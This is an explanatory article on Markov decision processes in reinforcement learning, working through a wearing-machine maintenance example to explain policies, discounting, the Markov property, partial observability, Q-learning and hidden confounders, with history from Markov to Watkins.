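# Markov decision processes in reinforcement learning and the Markov property

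## Agents, observations, rewards and histories

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world, observes the results and collects rewards. The American mathematician Richard Bellman described it in 1957. Operations researchers use it to plan repairs and run production, and it underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked answers. It is named after Andrey Markov, a Russian mathematician who studied random sequences in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the present one. An MDP makes a similar assumption, called the Markov property, that once the present state and action are known, knowing the past does not improve a forecast of what comes next. The effect of this assumption is easiest to see by starting from a more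 general setting, in which the past may matter.

### The loop

The model divides the world into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything else. The agent receives observations from the environment, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compare to readings from a robot's sensors. An observation depends on the environment's state but may reveal only part of it. The boundary between agent and environment is seldom the physical edge of a body. The same textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's motors and sensors.

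Time runs in steps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is always a single number, together with a new observation Oₜ₊₁, and the agent chooses again. The interaction leaves a trail:

O₀, A₀, R₁, O₁, A₁, R₂, O₂, A₂, R₃, …

The reward for action A₀ is numbered 1 because it arrives with observation O₁. Many writers number it 0 instead, but this is only a difference in notation. Steps need not all last the same amount of time. A step can be a few milliseconds of motor control or the month between two inspections.

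Szepesvári's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describe the same loop in programming terms. The environment is code with a single function, "step", that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. The code may draw random numbers and keep variables that the agent cannot read. These hidden variables are the main reason an agent may need memory.

The reward alone defines the agent's task. A designer might give +1 for a won game of chess, or −1 for every step a robot spends in a maze. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for language-model agents, where the action is a piece of text or a call to a software tool, the observation might be a web page or the output of a program, and the reward might record whether the answer was correct.

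### A machine that wears out

Consider a machine that is always in one of three conditions: good, worn or stopped. At each step, if the machine is working, an operator can either run it, which brings in 10, or service it, which brings in nothing but leaves it in good condition at the next step. If the machine has stopped, the operator must repair it, which costs 50 and also leaves it in good condition at the next step. Running wears the machine, and a worn machine is more likely to stop than a good one.

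A good machine and a worn one earn the same reward and look the same to the operator, who sees only "working" or "stopped".

Maintenance research has dealt with this kind of problem for decades. Zhang, Castro and Gamiz (2026), in *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability*, review models in which the decision-maker knows only whether the system has failed. They explain that such models are needed because sensors may track a motor's condition continuously while wear on a gear shows up only indirectly, as vibration or noise. *Analytical Solution to a Partially Observable Machine Maintenance Problem with Obvious Failures* (2022) studies a problem closer to the present example. In that problem, failure is visible but the two working conditions are not, and the decision-maker chooses between production, preventive replacement and an inspection that reveals the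 condition. Even for this simple machine, the best plan can take six different structures. The operator in the present example cannot inspect the machine and has only the logbook.

### Histories and policies

The logbook is what the theory calls the history: everything the agent has seen and done so far, including the current observation. At step t it is

Hₜ = (O₀, A₀, R₁, O₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Rₜ, Oₜ).

After two uneventful steps the operator's history reads: working, run, 10, working, run, 10, working.

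Definitions differ over whether the history includes rewards. Szepesvári includes them, as do Li and colleagues. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, keep only actions and observations. Sutton and Barto do the same when they treat incomplete observations, because they assume the reward can be worked out from the observation. The choice makes no difference for the machine, since the last observation and action determine the income. It would matter if a worn machine earned 8 instead of 10, because the income would then reveal the wear, and leaving it out of the history would discard the best evidence available.

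A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, from the history. "Run the machine whenever it is working" is a policy that needs only the current observation. "Service it after every third run" also needs the log, because the observation "working" does not show how many runs have gone by. Szepesvári's only restriction is that the rule may use only past information and perhaps some extra randomness, such as a coin toss. A rule that depends on the environment's hidden variables, such as "service it when it is worn", is not a policy, because the operator cannot observe the wear.

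Textbooks often define a policy more narrowly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines it as a map from states, rather than histories, to action probabilities. This suits a book that assumes the Markov property from the start, but it excludes every policy that uses the past. Finding out whether the past matters therefore requires the wider definition, which lets a policy depend on the history.

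### Return and discounting

The agent's aim is a large total of rewards over time, and the usual way of totalling them gives later rewards less weight. The return from step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the operator runs the machine twice, after which it stops and needs a repair. The rewards are 10, 10 and −50, and over these three steps the return is

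10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × (−50) = 10 + 9 − 40.5 = −21.5.

If the operator had run the machine, serviced it and run it again without a stoppage, the three rewards would have been 10, 0 and 10, for a return of 10 + 0 + 8.1 = 18.1. Comparing the returns after only three steps slightly undervalues the earlier sequence, which ends with the machine as good as new, while this one ends with a step of wear since the service. For this reason, the return normally includes later rewards too.

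Working backwards from the final reward gives the same total, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return that follows it: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. In the first case, the final −50 gives a return of 10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −35 one step earlier and 10 + 0.9 × (−35) = −21.5 at the start. Nearly every method for solving MDPs uses this identity.

Besides its economic purpose, discounting makes it possible to compare rewards that continue forever. Without it, a machine that ran forever would earn an infinite total, and so would one that earned half as much per step, so the totals could not rank them. With γ at 0.9, the first is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 and the second 50. The choice of γ also affects behaviour. An operator with γ = 0 cares only about the next reward and will never service a working machine, since running it brings 10 and servicing it brings nothing. If the interaction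 has a fixed end, such as the last move of a game, the sum is finite and γ can be 1.

Because outcomes are partly random, the same policy can produce a high return one time and a low one the next. The agent therefore tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities.

### What the past can tell

Whether a history is worth keeping depends on what it reveals about the future, and the tool for measuring that is conditional probability. The probability of x given y is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of y:

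P(x | y) = P(x, y) / P(y).

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a small example with two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1. Someone picks one of them, each with probability 0.5, and tosses it repeatedly without knowing which it is.

Before any toss, the chance of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The chance that the first two tosses both come up heads is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. The chance of heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is therefore 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. The first head raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.82 because it is evidence about which coin is being tossed. The lecture extends the example to ten heads in a row, after which the coin is almost certainly A and the chance of an eleventh head is practically 0.9.

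If the person can see that the coin is A, they know the chance of heads is 0.9 on every toss, so earlier results don't change their forecast for the next toss.

The second situation is an instance of conditional independence. Two things x and y are conditionally independent given a third, z, if

P(x | y, z) = P(x | z)

for all their possible values. In the words of the Oxford lecture notes *Conditional Independence*, once z is known, y "provides no additional information" for predicting x. The tosses are independent given the coin and dependent without it. Nothing about the coins themselves differs between the two cases. Only the knowledge of the person tossing does.

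The machine's operator is like the person who cannot see the coin. Two operators may both observe "working" when one has just serviced their machine and the other has run theirs for twenty steps. The second machine is more likely to be worn, and so more likely to stop on the next run. An operator who uses the log can therefore predict stoppages better, which is worth money when each one costs 50. Unlike the coin's bias, which is fixed, the machine's condition changes, partly because of the operator's actions.

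### Why nobody wants to keep the whole log

If the past is informative, an agent could remember all of it, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Each step adds one action and one observation to the history, so the number of possible histories is multiplied at each step by the number of actions times the number of observations (Malekzadeh and Plataniotis, 2022, *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning*). With two actions and two observations, it quadruples at each step.

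The machine's rules exclude some histories. A stopped machine can only be repaired, and a serviced or repaired machine is always working at the next step. The number of histories that these rules permit grows by a factor of at most about 2.4 per step. The table starts both counts from a single first observation, which is "working" for the machine.

| Steps | Two actions and two observations, all combinations possible | The machine, at most |
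|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 64 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 8,119 |
| 30 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.7 × 10¹¹ |

Pruning reduces the number of possible histories, but not enough. A month of daily decisions about one simple machine still allows hundreds of billions of them.

The number of policies grows even faster than the number of histories. A deterministic policy must specify an action for every possible history. With 64 possible histories at step 3 and two actions for each, there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible rules for that step alone. The number of histories is the exponent in this count, so Malekzadeh and Plataniotis understate the growth when they describe the set of policies as undergoing the same exponential growth as the histories.

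Pineau and colleagues call this growth the "curse of history". They liken planning with incomplete observations to a search through possible histories that starts with short ones and moves on to longer ones, so each extra step of planning multiplies the work. For an agent that reads web pages and writes text, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by far more than four, because the range of possible actions and observations is enormous. An agent that has to learn from experience has a further problem, which Sutton and Barto consider more fundamental. Each history is longer than the last, so in an uninterrupted interaction the agent never encounters the same full history twice and can't apply what it learned about one to that same history again.

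Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, note that when a planner sees the state and knows the probabilities that govern it, the best plan can ignore the history and use only the current state and the time. With K states, K actions and K steps, finding that plan takes on the order of K⁴ operations, because at each step the planner goes through every state, action and possible next state. For K = 30, that is 810,000 operations, a trivial amount of computing.

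If a machine has a gauge that reads "good", "worn" or "stopped", its operator can choose what to do from the current reading and throw the logbook away. An operator who sees only "working" would lose money by throwing the logbook away, even though the machine, its wear and its costs are the same. Whether an agent can ignore its history therefore depends on what it can currently observe.

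## The definition of a Markov decision process

With a gauge that shows its condition, the machine is a Markov decision process. A finite MDP, meaning one with finitely many states, actions and rewards, has six parts:

- A set of states, S. The machine has three: good, worn and stopped.
- For each state s, a set of available actions, A(s). The operator can run or service a machine that is good or worn, and can only repair one that has stopped.
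- A set of rewards, R. Here they are 10, 0 and −50.
- A dynamics function, p(s', r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s' and the reward is r after the agent takes action a in state s.
- An initial distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state. The machine always starts good.
- A discount factor γ, or else a horizon, which is the number of steps until the process ends. The machine runs on without a fixed end, with γ = 0.9.

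Authors differ on what belongs in this list. Szepesvári specifies the MDP by the function p alone. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, count the horizon among the basic components but introduce the initial distribution only when they add a policy. They also distinguish a Markov decision process from a Markov decision *problem*, which includes a criterion for ranking policies, but follow common usage in calling both processes.

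The available actions can depend on the state. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a can-collecting robot decides when to recharge, but "recharge" is not an option when its battery is high, because recharging then would be foolish. Servicing a good machine is just as wasteful, but "service" has to stay on the operator's list. If it were missing when the machine was good, an operator without the gauge would know from its absence that the machine was good.

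### The dynamics function

For each state and available action, the values of p over all next states and rewards add up to 1. The machine has five such pairs of state and action, and each has nine combinations of next state and reward (three states times three rewards), so p has 45 values, of which seven are nonzero.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | good | 10 | 0.8 |
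| good | run | worn | 10 | 0.2 |
| good | service | good | 0 | 1 |
| worn | run | worn | 10 | 0.5 |
| worn | run | stopped | 10 | 0.5 |
| worn | service | good | 0 | 1 |
| stopped | repair | good | −50 | 1 |

A run that ends in a stoppage still brings in its 10, and the cost of 50 comes one step later, with the repair.

Many books work with two smaller functions, both of which follow from p. Adding up over the rewards gives the transition probabilities:

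p(s' | s, a) = Σᵣ p(s', r | s, a).

Weighting each reward by its probability gives the expected reward:

r(s, a) = Σᵣ r × Σₛ' p(s', r | s, a).

When the operator runs a worn machine, the expected reward is 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10. If a stoppage spoils part of the output, so that a run ending in one brings in only 4, the expected reward is 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7. Some authors separate the two outcomes with a function r(s, a, s'), which is the expected reward given the next state as well. In the second example, it equals 10 if the machine is still worn afterwards and 4 if it has stopped.

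The transition probabilities and expected rewards are enough to compute any policy's expected return, but they leave out the spread of the rewards. A run that always brings in 10 and one that brings in 0 or 20 with equal probability have the same expected reward r(s, a). Puterman and Chan point out that most of the literature assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who would be indifferent between the two. An operator who would go bankrupt after a few zeros would prefer the steady 10, and needs the full function to tell the two runs apart.

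### The same model as an equation with noise

An equivalent definition separates the randomness of the environment from its mechanics:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Wₜ).

Here f is a function with no randomness in it, and Wₜ is a random draw, which engineers call noise. A similar function of the same three inputs gives the reward. Szepesvári compares this to rewriting a program so that it makes all its random draws in advance, stores them in a table and takes the next one whenever it needs one. The rest of the program is then deterministic.

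For the machine, let Wₜ be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the operator runs a good machine, it stays good when Wₜ is below 0.8 and becomes worn otherwise. If the operator runs a worn machine, it stays worn when Wₜ is below 0.5 and stops otherwise. Service and repair make the machine good for any value of Wₜ. The same construction works for any finite MDP. For each state and action, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and the piece that contains Wₜ determines the next state and reward. Conversely, p(s', r | s, a) is the probability that Wₜ makes the functions return s' and r.

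The two definitions agree if each draw is independent of the other draws and of the initial state. Without that independence, the next state can depend on the past even when the current state is known. Suppose the same draw W were used at every step, as it might be if W represented the quality of the metal in all the machine's parts. A machine that was still good after one run would have a W below 0.8, so it would stay good however long it ran. A machine that became worn would have a W of at least 0.8, so its next run would certainly stop it, although the chance in the table is 0.5. An operator with a log could then forecast better than one with only the gauge.

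Dependence between the initial state and later noise can also break the Markov property. Suppose the draws are independent of one another, but the machine starts good exactly when W₁ is below 0.5, and worn otherwise. The operator services it at step 0, so the gauge reads "good" at step 1 in either case, and then runs it. If the machine started good, W₁ is below 0.5 and the machine is sure to stay good. If it started worn, W₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the chance that W₁ is below 0.8 and the machine stays good is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The two cases average to 0.8, as in the table, but the forecast still depends on the starting condition, even though the service should have removed its effect.

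The agent's choices also must not depend on the coming draw, Wₜ. An operator who could foresee Wₜ and ran a worn machine only when it was below 0.5 would never see a worn machine stop. Such a rule is not a policy, and neither is one that depends on hidden wear.

### An MDP needs a policy to become a random process

Despite its name, a Markov decision process does not by itself define a random process, because it does not specify which actions the agent takes. With the same MDP, starting state and noise, different actions can produce different histories. For example, a machine starts in good condition and the noise is fixed at 0.85, 0.3 and 0.6. If the operator always runs the machine, it becomes worn, stays worn and then stops. If the operator services it whenever it is worn, it becomes worn, returns to good condition and stays there.

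A policy and an initial distribution determine the probability of every history. This is the probability of the initial state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability of the environment's response. Under "always run", the machine goes from good to worn to stopped in its first two steps with probability 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Puterman and Chan observe that the earlier history affects only the policy's factors in this product, because the environment's factors depend only on the current state and action.

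A stationary policy, which applies the same rule to the current state at every step, turns the MDP into a Markov chain with rewards. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Under "always run", the machine moves from good to worn with probability 0.2, from worn to stopped with probability 0.5, and from stopped to good with probability 1. Over a long period it must enter each condition as often as it leaves it, so it spends 62.5% of its time good, 25% worn and 12.5% stopped. The average income per step is 0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 50 = 2.5.

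Under "service when worn", the machine never stops. It is good five-sixths of the time and worn one-sixth, so the average income is 10 × 5/6, or about 8.33. Two other deterministic stationary policies service a good machine, so they earn nothing once the machine is good.

A policy that uses the history need not produce a Markov chain. Suppose the policy is "service after every third run" and the gauge reads "good". If the machine has had one run since its last service, the operator runs it again and it stays good with probability 0.8. If it has had three, the operator services it and it stays good with probability 1. The current condition alone doesn't determine the probabilities for the next one, because the operator's choice also depends on the number of runs since the last service. The dynamics function is unchanged, so the probabilities given both the condition and the action are still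 those in the table. "Markov" in the name refers to these probabilities, and Puterman and Chan warn that it does not mean every policy produces a Markov chain.

### Chains, bandits and hidden conditions

Three related models differ from the MDP in what the agent can choose, change or see.

| Model | Does an agent choose actions? | Does the state change? | Does the agent see the state? | Version of the machine |
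|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | no | yes | there is no agent | a machine under a fixed maintenance rule |
| Bandit | yes | no, there is only one | yes | a machine that never wears, with several speeds |
| MDP | yes | yes | yes | a machine with a gauge |
| POMDP | yes | yes | only in part | a machine that shows only "working" or "stopped" |

A bandit has only one state, so an action affects only the immediate reward, and someone who knows the average payoffs should always take the action with the highest one. This rule can fail in an MDP with more states. Running the machine has the highest immediate reward in both working conditions, but always running it earns 2.5 per step when 8.33 is possible.

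A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has the same kind of dynamics function, plus the probability of each observation the agent can make in each state. For the machine without a gauge, those probabilities are all 0 or 1.

### Changing dynamics, continuous states and endings

The dynamics may vary with time. If heat makes a worn machine more likely to stop in summer, the table needs one version for each season. Puterman and Chan allow for such changes by adding a time-step subscript to their transition probabilities and rewards. Alternatively, the state can include the season. Three conditions and four seasons make twelve states, and one dynamics function then covers the whole year.

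A fixed horizon makes the best action depend on the time left, even if the dynamics never change. Suppose the factory closes after a known number of steps and later rewards are not discounted. With one step left, running a worn machine brings in 10 and servicing it brings in nothing, so the operator should run it. With two steps left, running it brings in 10 now, then 10 if it keeps working or −50 if it stops, each with probability 0.5, for an expected total of 10 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −10. Servicing it and then running it brings in 0 + 10 = 10, so the operator should service it first. The best policy depends only on the gauge reading and the number of steps left, so it is a Markov policy, but it is not stationary. If the machine had a resale value, the calculation would have to include it. Puterman and Chan allow for this with a final reward, also called a scrap value, that depends on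 the state in which the process ends.

Finite sets are convenient, but Szepesvári insists that MDPs do not require them. Finite sets can also be large. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. If the gauge showed wear in fractions of a millimetre, the state would be continuous and any exact reading would typically have probability zero. The dynamics function would then be a probability density, whose area over a range of readings gives the probability of that range, and integrals would replace the sums. The equation with noise would not change. For instance, tomorrow's wear might equal today's wear plus a random amount.

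Many tasks come in episodes, such as games or trips through a maze. An MDP can represent the end of an episode with an absorbing state, which leads only to itself with a reward of 0. The return is then the same whether the sum stops at the end of the episode or continues forever. If the owner scraps the machine as soon as it stops, "stopped" becomes an absorbing state. Under "always run", a new machine runs on average 1 / 0.2 = 5 times until it is worn and 1 / 0.5 = 2 more times until it stops, so its expected total income without discounting is 70.

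The absorbing state does not by itself make discounting unnecessary. An operator who services the machine whenever it is worn will never scrap it, so the undiscounted total is infinite. For undiscounted tasks, Watkins and Dayan (1992) assume in *Q-Learning* that the process is certain to reach an absorbing state whatever the agent does, which keeps the returns finite, as a discount factor below 1 does in other tasks.

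Discounting can represent an uncertain ending. Puterman and Chan show that the expected discounted return equals the expected undiscounted total in a process that may end at random at any step, as long as the ending does not depend on the agent's decisions. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a 10% chance after each step that the factory closes for good. The factory then stays open for ten steps on average, so a machine that earns 10 per step earns 100 in expectation, equal to its discounted return.

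### Where the agent ends

The definition assumes a boundary between agent and environment, and the same physical situation allows several. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses driving as an example. The actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the torque on the tyres, the twitches of the driver's muscles, or the choice of where to go, and each gives a different MDP. The choice of states, actions and rewards determines the boundary. One agent can also be part of another's environment, as when a high-level controller sets goals for a low-level one.

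In the machine example, "service" may mean asking a mechanic to do the work. If the mechanic botches one job in twenty, servicing a worn machine returns it to "good" with probability 0.95 and leaves it worn with probability 0.05. The mechanic's reliability belongs in the dynamics function because the operator controls the request but not the result. If the modeller treated the operator and mechanic together as the agent, the actions would be the individual steps of the repair.

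The boundary between agent and environment does not depend on what the agent knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works, as a person can know every rule of a Rubik's cube, and still find the task hard. The same chapter always places the calculation of rewards outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the same body or computer, because an agent that could set its own rewards at will would have no task left.

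### Where the model came from

*Markov and the Creation of Markov Chains* (Seneta, 2020) dates Markov's first paper on these chains to 1906. Markov was arguing with another Russian mathematician, Pavel Nekrasov, about the law of large numbers, by which the average of many random results settles near its expected value. Nekrasov claimed that the law applied only to independent events. Because social statistics also follow the law, he concluded that people's actions must be independent of one another and therefore free. Markov refuted the premise by constructing dependent sequences that obey the law. In 1913 he presented an analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, after hours of sifting through the text for patterns (*First Links in the Markov Chain*, American Scientist, 2013).

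Markov's chains contained no decisions. Bellman's work at RAND, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force, introduced them. A colleague there suggested in 1949 that he study decisions made in several stages. In a passage from his autobiography, reprinted in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002), Bellman recalls realising that the solution to such a problem was a policy, a rule for choosing what to do, rather than a list of numbers.

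Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied an equation that arises from replacing industrial equipment. In the notation used here it is

f_N(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) f_{N−1}(s') ],

where f_N(s) is the best expected total over N remaining steps from state s. The calculation for the factory that is about to close is this equation with N = 1 and N = 2. Bellman proved that if every decision leaves at least some fixed positive chance of moving from any state to any other, f_N(s) grows like N times a constant, and the constant is the same for every starting state. In the long run, where the process started makes no difference to the income per step. The machine breaks Bellman's condition, since a good machine cannot stop in one step, but it has such a constant too, the 8.33 of "service when worn".

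Bellman's own example was also a machine, which at each stage produced a perfect item, produced a defective one or broke down. It had several possible sources of trouble, and the operator could inspect them, replace parts or carry on. The state recorded how many items the machine had made since each source was last examined. An operator can read this state from a log without seeing the hidden faults. These counts are enough because Bellman assumed that the chance of failure at each source depended only on its count.

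The American engineer Ronald Howard came to Markov decision processes while working out which customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck should receive a catalogue. In a memoir first published in 1978, Howard describes a model with about 50 states and one transition per season. The reward was the marginal profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues, and the probabilities came from special runs of the company's addressing system. Howard's team found the best policy by repeatedly applying an equation like Bellman's on vacuum-tube computers. The policy did not maximise immediate profit, but it raised the predicted profitability of the catalogue business by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year, and a trial on a closely monitored group of customers confirmed the increase.

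That experience led Howard to policy iteration, a method that works out the value of a policy, improves the policy and repeats. He did not know that Bellman had already published similar ideas. Because the Sears work was secret, Howard had to use artificial examples when he presented the method in 1960.

All this work assumed that the planner knew the dynamics function. In *Turing Award 2025*, a recollection on his web page, the British computer scientist Christopher Watkins describes how reinforcement learning came to use MDPs. In 1987 Richard Sutton gave him a paper on a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins looked for a theory to explain why the program worked, and found MDPs in a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus in his employer's library. He then asked what a small animal living inside an MDP could learn if it did not know the probabilities and met the states one at a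 time.

His answer, in the thesis *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), included a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it replaces the old number with

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s', b) ],

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in the next state. Suppose all the numbers start at 0, α is 0.5, and the operator runs a good machine that stays good. Q(good, run) becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the same thing happens again, it becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 5) = 9.75. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 appear nowhere in the calculation. They make themselves felt through how often each outcome occurs.

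Watkins and Dayan proved that these numbers converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, each state-action pair has its own stored number, every action is tried infinitely often in every state, and the learning rates shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The proof also assumes that the world is a Markov process the agent controls, and that the agent can observe the world's state at every step. The machine's operator can do this only with the gauge.

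## What the Markov property requires of the probabilities

The guarantee for Q-learning covers the operator with a gauge but not the one without, although both run the same machine. What separates them is a condition on probabilities. Let h be a history up to step t, and let s be the state at that step. The Markov property holds if

P(Sₜ₊₁ = s', Rₜ₊₁ = r | Hₜ = h, Aₜ = a) = p(s', r | s, a)

for every step t, next state s' and reward r, and for every history h and action a that occur together with positive probability. The left-hand side is the forecast of someone who has read the whole log. The right-hand side is the forecast of someone who sees only the current state. The property holds when the two forecasts always agree. Histories of probability zero drop out because a conditional probability is a ratio, and for them the ratio has no value.

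The Markov property applies to the next state and the reward together. Suppose the owner pays a bonus of 5 for every third run since the last service. The gauge readings still follow the table of dynamics, so the log does not help to predict the next reading. But a run now earns 15 or 10 depending on how many runs have come since the last service, which the gauge does not show, so the property fails.

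The Markov property also applies to the next state and reward jointly, so checking each separately is not enough. Suppose running another machine earns 0 or 20 and leaves it good or worn, with equal probabilities in each case. Just after a service, an income of 20 always comes with wear, and at all other times it never does. The log doesn't help forecast the income or the condition alone, but it does help forecast the pair. This failure doesn't change the expected return, because the expected return adds the income to the value of the next condition. It does change the spread of returns, which matters to an operator who could go bankrupt.

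### Two pasts with the same present

Szepesvári's test for failure of the Markov property compares two values of a feature of the earlier past, such as the number of runs since the last service. Both values must be able to precede the same current state and action. The property fails if some combination of next state and reward has a different probability in the two cases.

If the property held, every history that ends in s, followed by action a, would give the same probability p(s', r | s, a). The probability given only the feature is an average over the histories that share it, so it would also equal p(s', r | s, a). This would be true for both values of the feature, so the two probabilities could not differ.

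Suppose the operator sees only "working" or "stopped" and treats that observation as the state. When the machine is working and the operator runs it, the chance of seeing "stopped" next depends on the machine's history. Just after a service, the machine is good and cannot stop in one step, so the chance is 0. After one run since the service, the machine is worn with probability 0.2, and a worn machine stops half the time, so the chance is 0.1. The observation and action are the same in both cases but the probabilities differ, so the observations are not Markov.

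The probability that a working machine stops on its next run changes with the number of runs since its last service. Of 100 freshly serviced machines, 80 are good and 20 are worn after one run. After two runs, 64 are good, 26 are worn and 10 have stopped. An operator who knows only that a machine is still working after two runs knows it is one of the remaining 90. Half of the 26 worn machines will stop on the next run, so the probability that this machine stops is 13/90, or about 0.144.

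| Runs since the last service, with no stoppage | Chance that the machine is worn | Chance of "stopped" after one more run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.361 | 0.181 |
| very many | close to 0.4 | close to 0.2 |

The chance of stopping levels off because only worn machines stop, which removes them from the group still working. An operator with a gauge doesn't need the table, because a reading of "worn" means a 0.5 chance of stopping, however many runs came before.

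The test can prove that the Markov property fails but not that it holds, because two pasts that give the same forecast leave every other pair unchecked. For example, servicing the machine always leads to "working" and a reward of 0, whatever the log contains, but the observation still lacks the property because the forecast for running the machine depends on the log. The test also requires the true probabilities. An operator with a real log has only frequencies, which differ by chance even when the property holds, so detecting a failure from data requires statistical tests, which a later section covers.

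### Why it must hold under every policy

If the operator without a gauge services the machine at every step, the log repeats "working", service, 0. Nothing in it varies, so the past cannot improve the forecast, and the sequence has the Markov property. Only the policy has changed, and the machine still wears exactly as before when someone runs it.

When the Markov property depends on the policy in this way, relying on it can lead to a worse policy. Suppose an operator has alternated for years between running the machine and servicing it. Every run started from a good machine, so no run ended in a stoppage. In a model estimated from the log, running a working machine brings in 10 and leaves it working with probability 1. Under this model, running at every step would earn 10 per step, twice the 5 that alternating earns, but an operator who did so would actually earn 2.5 per step.

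No other number in the operator's model would be correct either, because the share of runs that end in a stoppage depends on when the operator services the machine, even though the observation, the action and the machine are the same. Over a long period, that share is 0 if the operator alternates between running and servicing the machine, about 0.08 if the operator services it after every third run, and one in seven, or about 0.14, if the operator never services it while it is working.

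Szepesvári distinguishes between a Markov sequence and a Markov state. A sequence of observations, actions and rewards may have the Markov property under one policy and lack it under another. An observation counts as a Markov state only if the sequence has the property under every policy that chooses actions based on the history. An agent needs this condition because learning to act means comparing policies, including ones it has never tried.

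Checking the Markov property under one well-chosen policy is enough to establish it for every policy. The probability of a history is a product of the policy's factors and the environment's factors. When some variables are hidden, the environment's factors must be summed over every course those variables could have taken. The policy's factors depend only on the history, so they come out of the sum and cancel from the numerator and denominator of P(s', r | h, a). This probability is therefore the same under any two policies that can reach history h and take action a there. For this check, policies differ only in which histories they reach. An operator who tosses a coin between running and servicing whenever the machine is working reaches all of them, so if the property holds under that policy, it holds under every other.

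### A mechanic who sees the wear

The cancellation depends on the policy using only the history. Suppose a mechanic who can see the wear runs the machine when it is good and services it when it is worn, which earns 8.33 per step. An operator who cannot see the wear inherits the mechanic's log of observations, actions and rewards.

No run in that log ends in a stoppage. The log also passes the failure test, because a run always leads to 10 and "working", and a service always leads to 0 and "working", whatever came before. Making the log longer would not reveal the problem. An operator who copies "run" blindly faces the chances in the table above, starting with 0, 0.1 and 0.144, and earns 2.5 per step.

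More careful copying does not solve the problem. In the log, the mechanic always runs the machine after a service. After a run, the mechanic runs it again with frequency 0.8 and services it with frequency 0.2. If the operator reproduces these frequencies with a random draw and treats a repair like a service, about one run in ten ends in a stoppage and the income is about 3.7 per step, less than half of what the mechanic earned with the same proportions of actions. The mechanic serviced the machine at the right moments, but the log does not record what made them right.

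Statisticians call the wear a hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and its outcome. In *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2016) show that, with a hidden confounder, data from watching someone else act generally differ from data from intervening oneself. The chance of a stoppage after a run, estimated from the log, is 0. But under the mechanic's policy the machine is worn one-sixth of the time. If someone overruled the mechanic at a random moment and ran the machine, it would stop with probability 1/6 × 0.5, or about 0.083.

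Zhang and Bareinboim's own example is a physician who decides at each visit whether to give a drug. The hospital records the patient's hormone level, the decision and the resulting health, but not the patient's mood or wealth, which influence both the decision and the health. In simulations, standard learning algorithms did no better than treating patients at random, and the physician did worse. Zhang and Bareinboim propose adding the physician's intended decision to the information the algorithm uses. The intention carries information about the unrecorded variables, even if acting on it would be a mistake. The same remedy would work perfectly for the machine, because an operator could learn the wear by asking the mechanic "would you run it now?"

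Confounding and a non-Markov state are separate problems, and the mechanic's log has both. In Zhang and Bareinboim's model, the hidden variables are drawn afresh at each step, so the recorded state keeps the Markov property for anyone who chooses actions from it, and only the logged data are misleading. Wear persists from one step to the next, so the operator's observation would lack the Markov property even without the mechanic. In the setting of *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025), which is closer to the mechanic's case, whoever collected the data chose actions using both the observed and the hidden state, and standard methods based on Bellman's equation give biased results.

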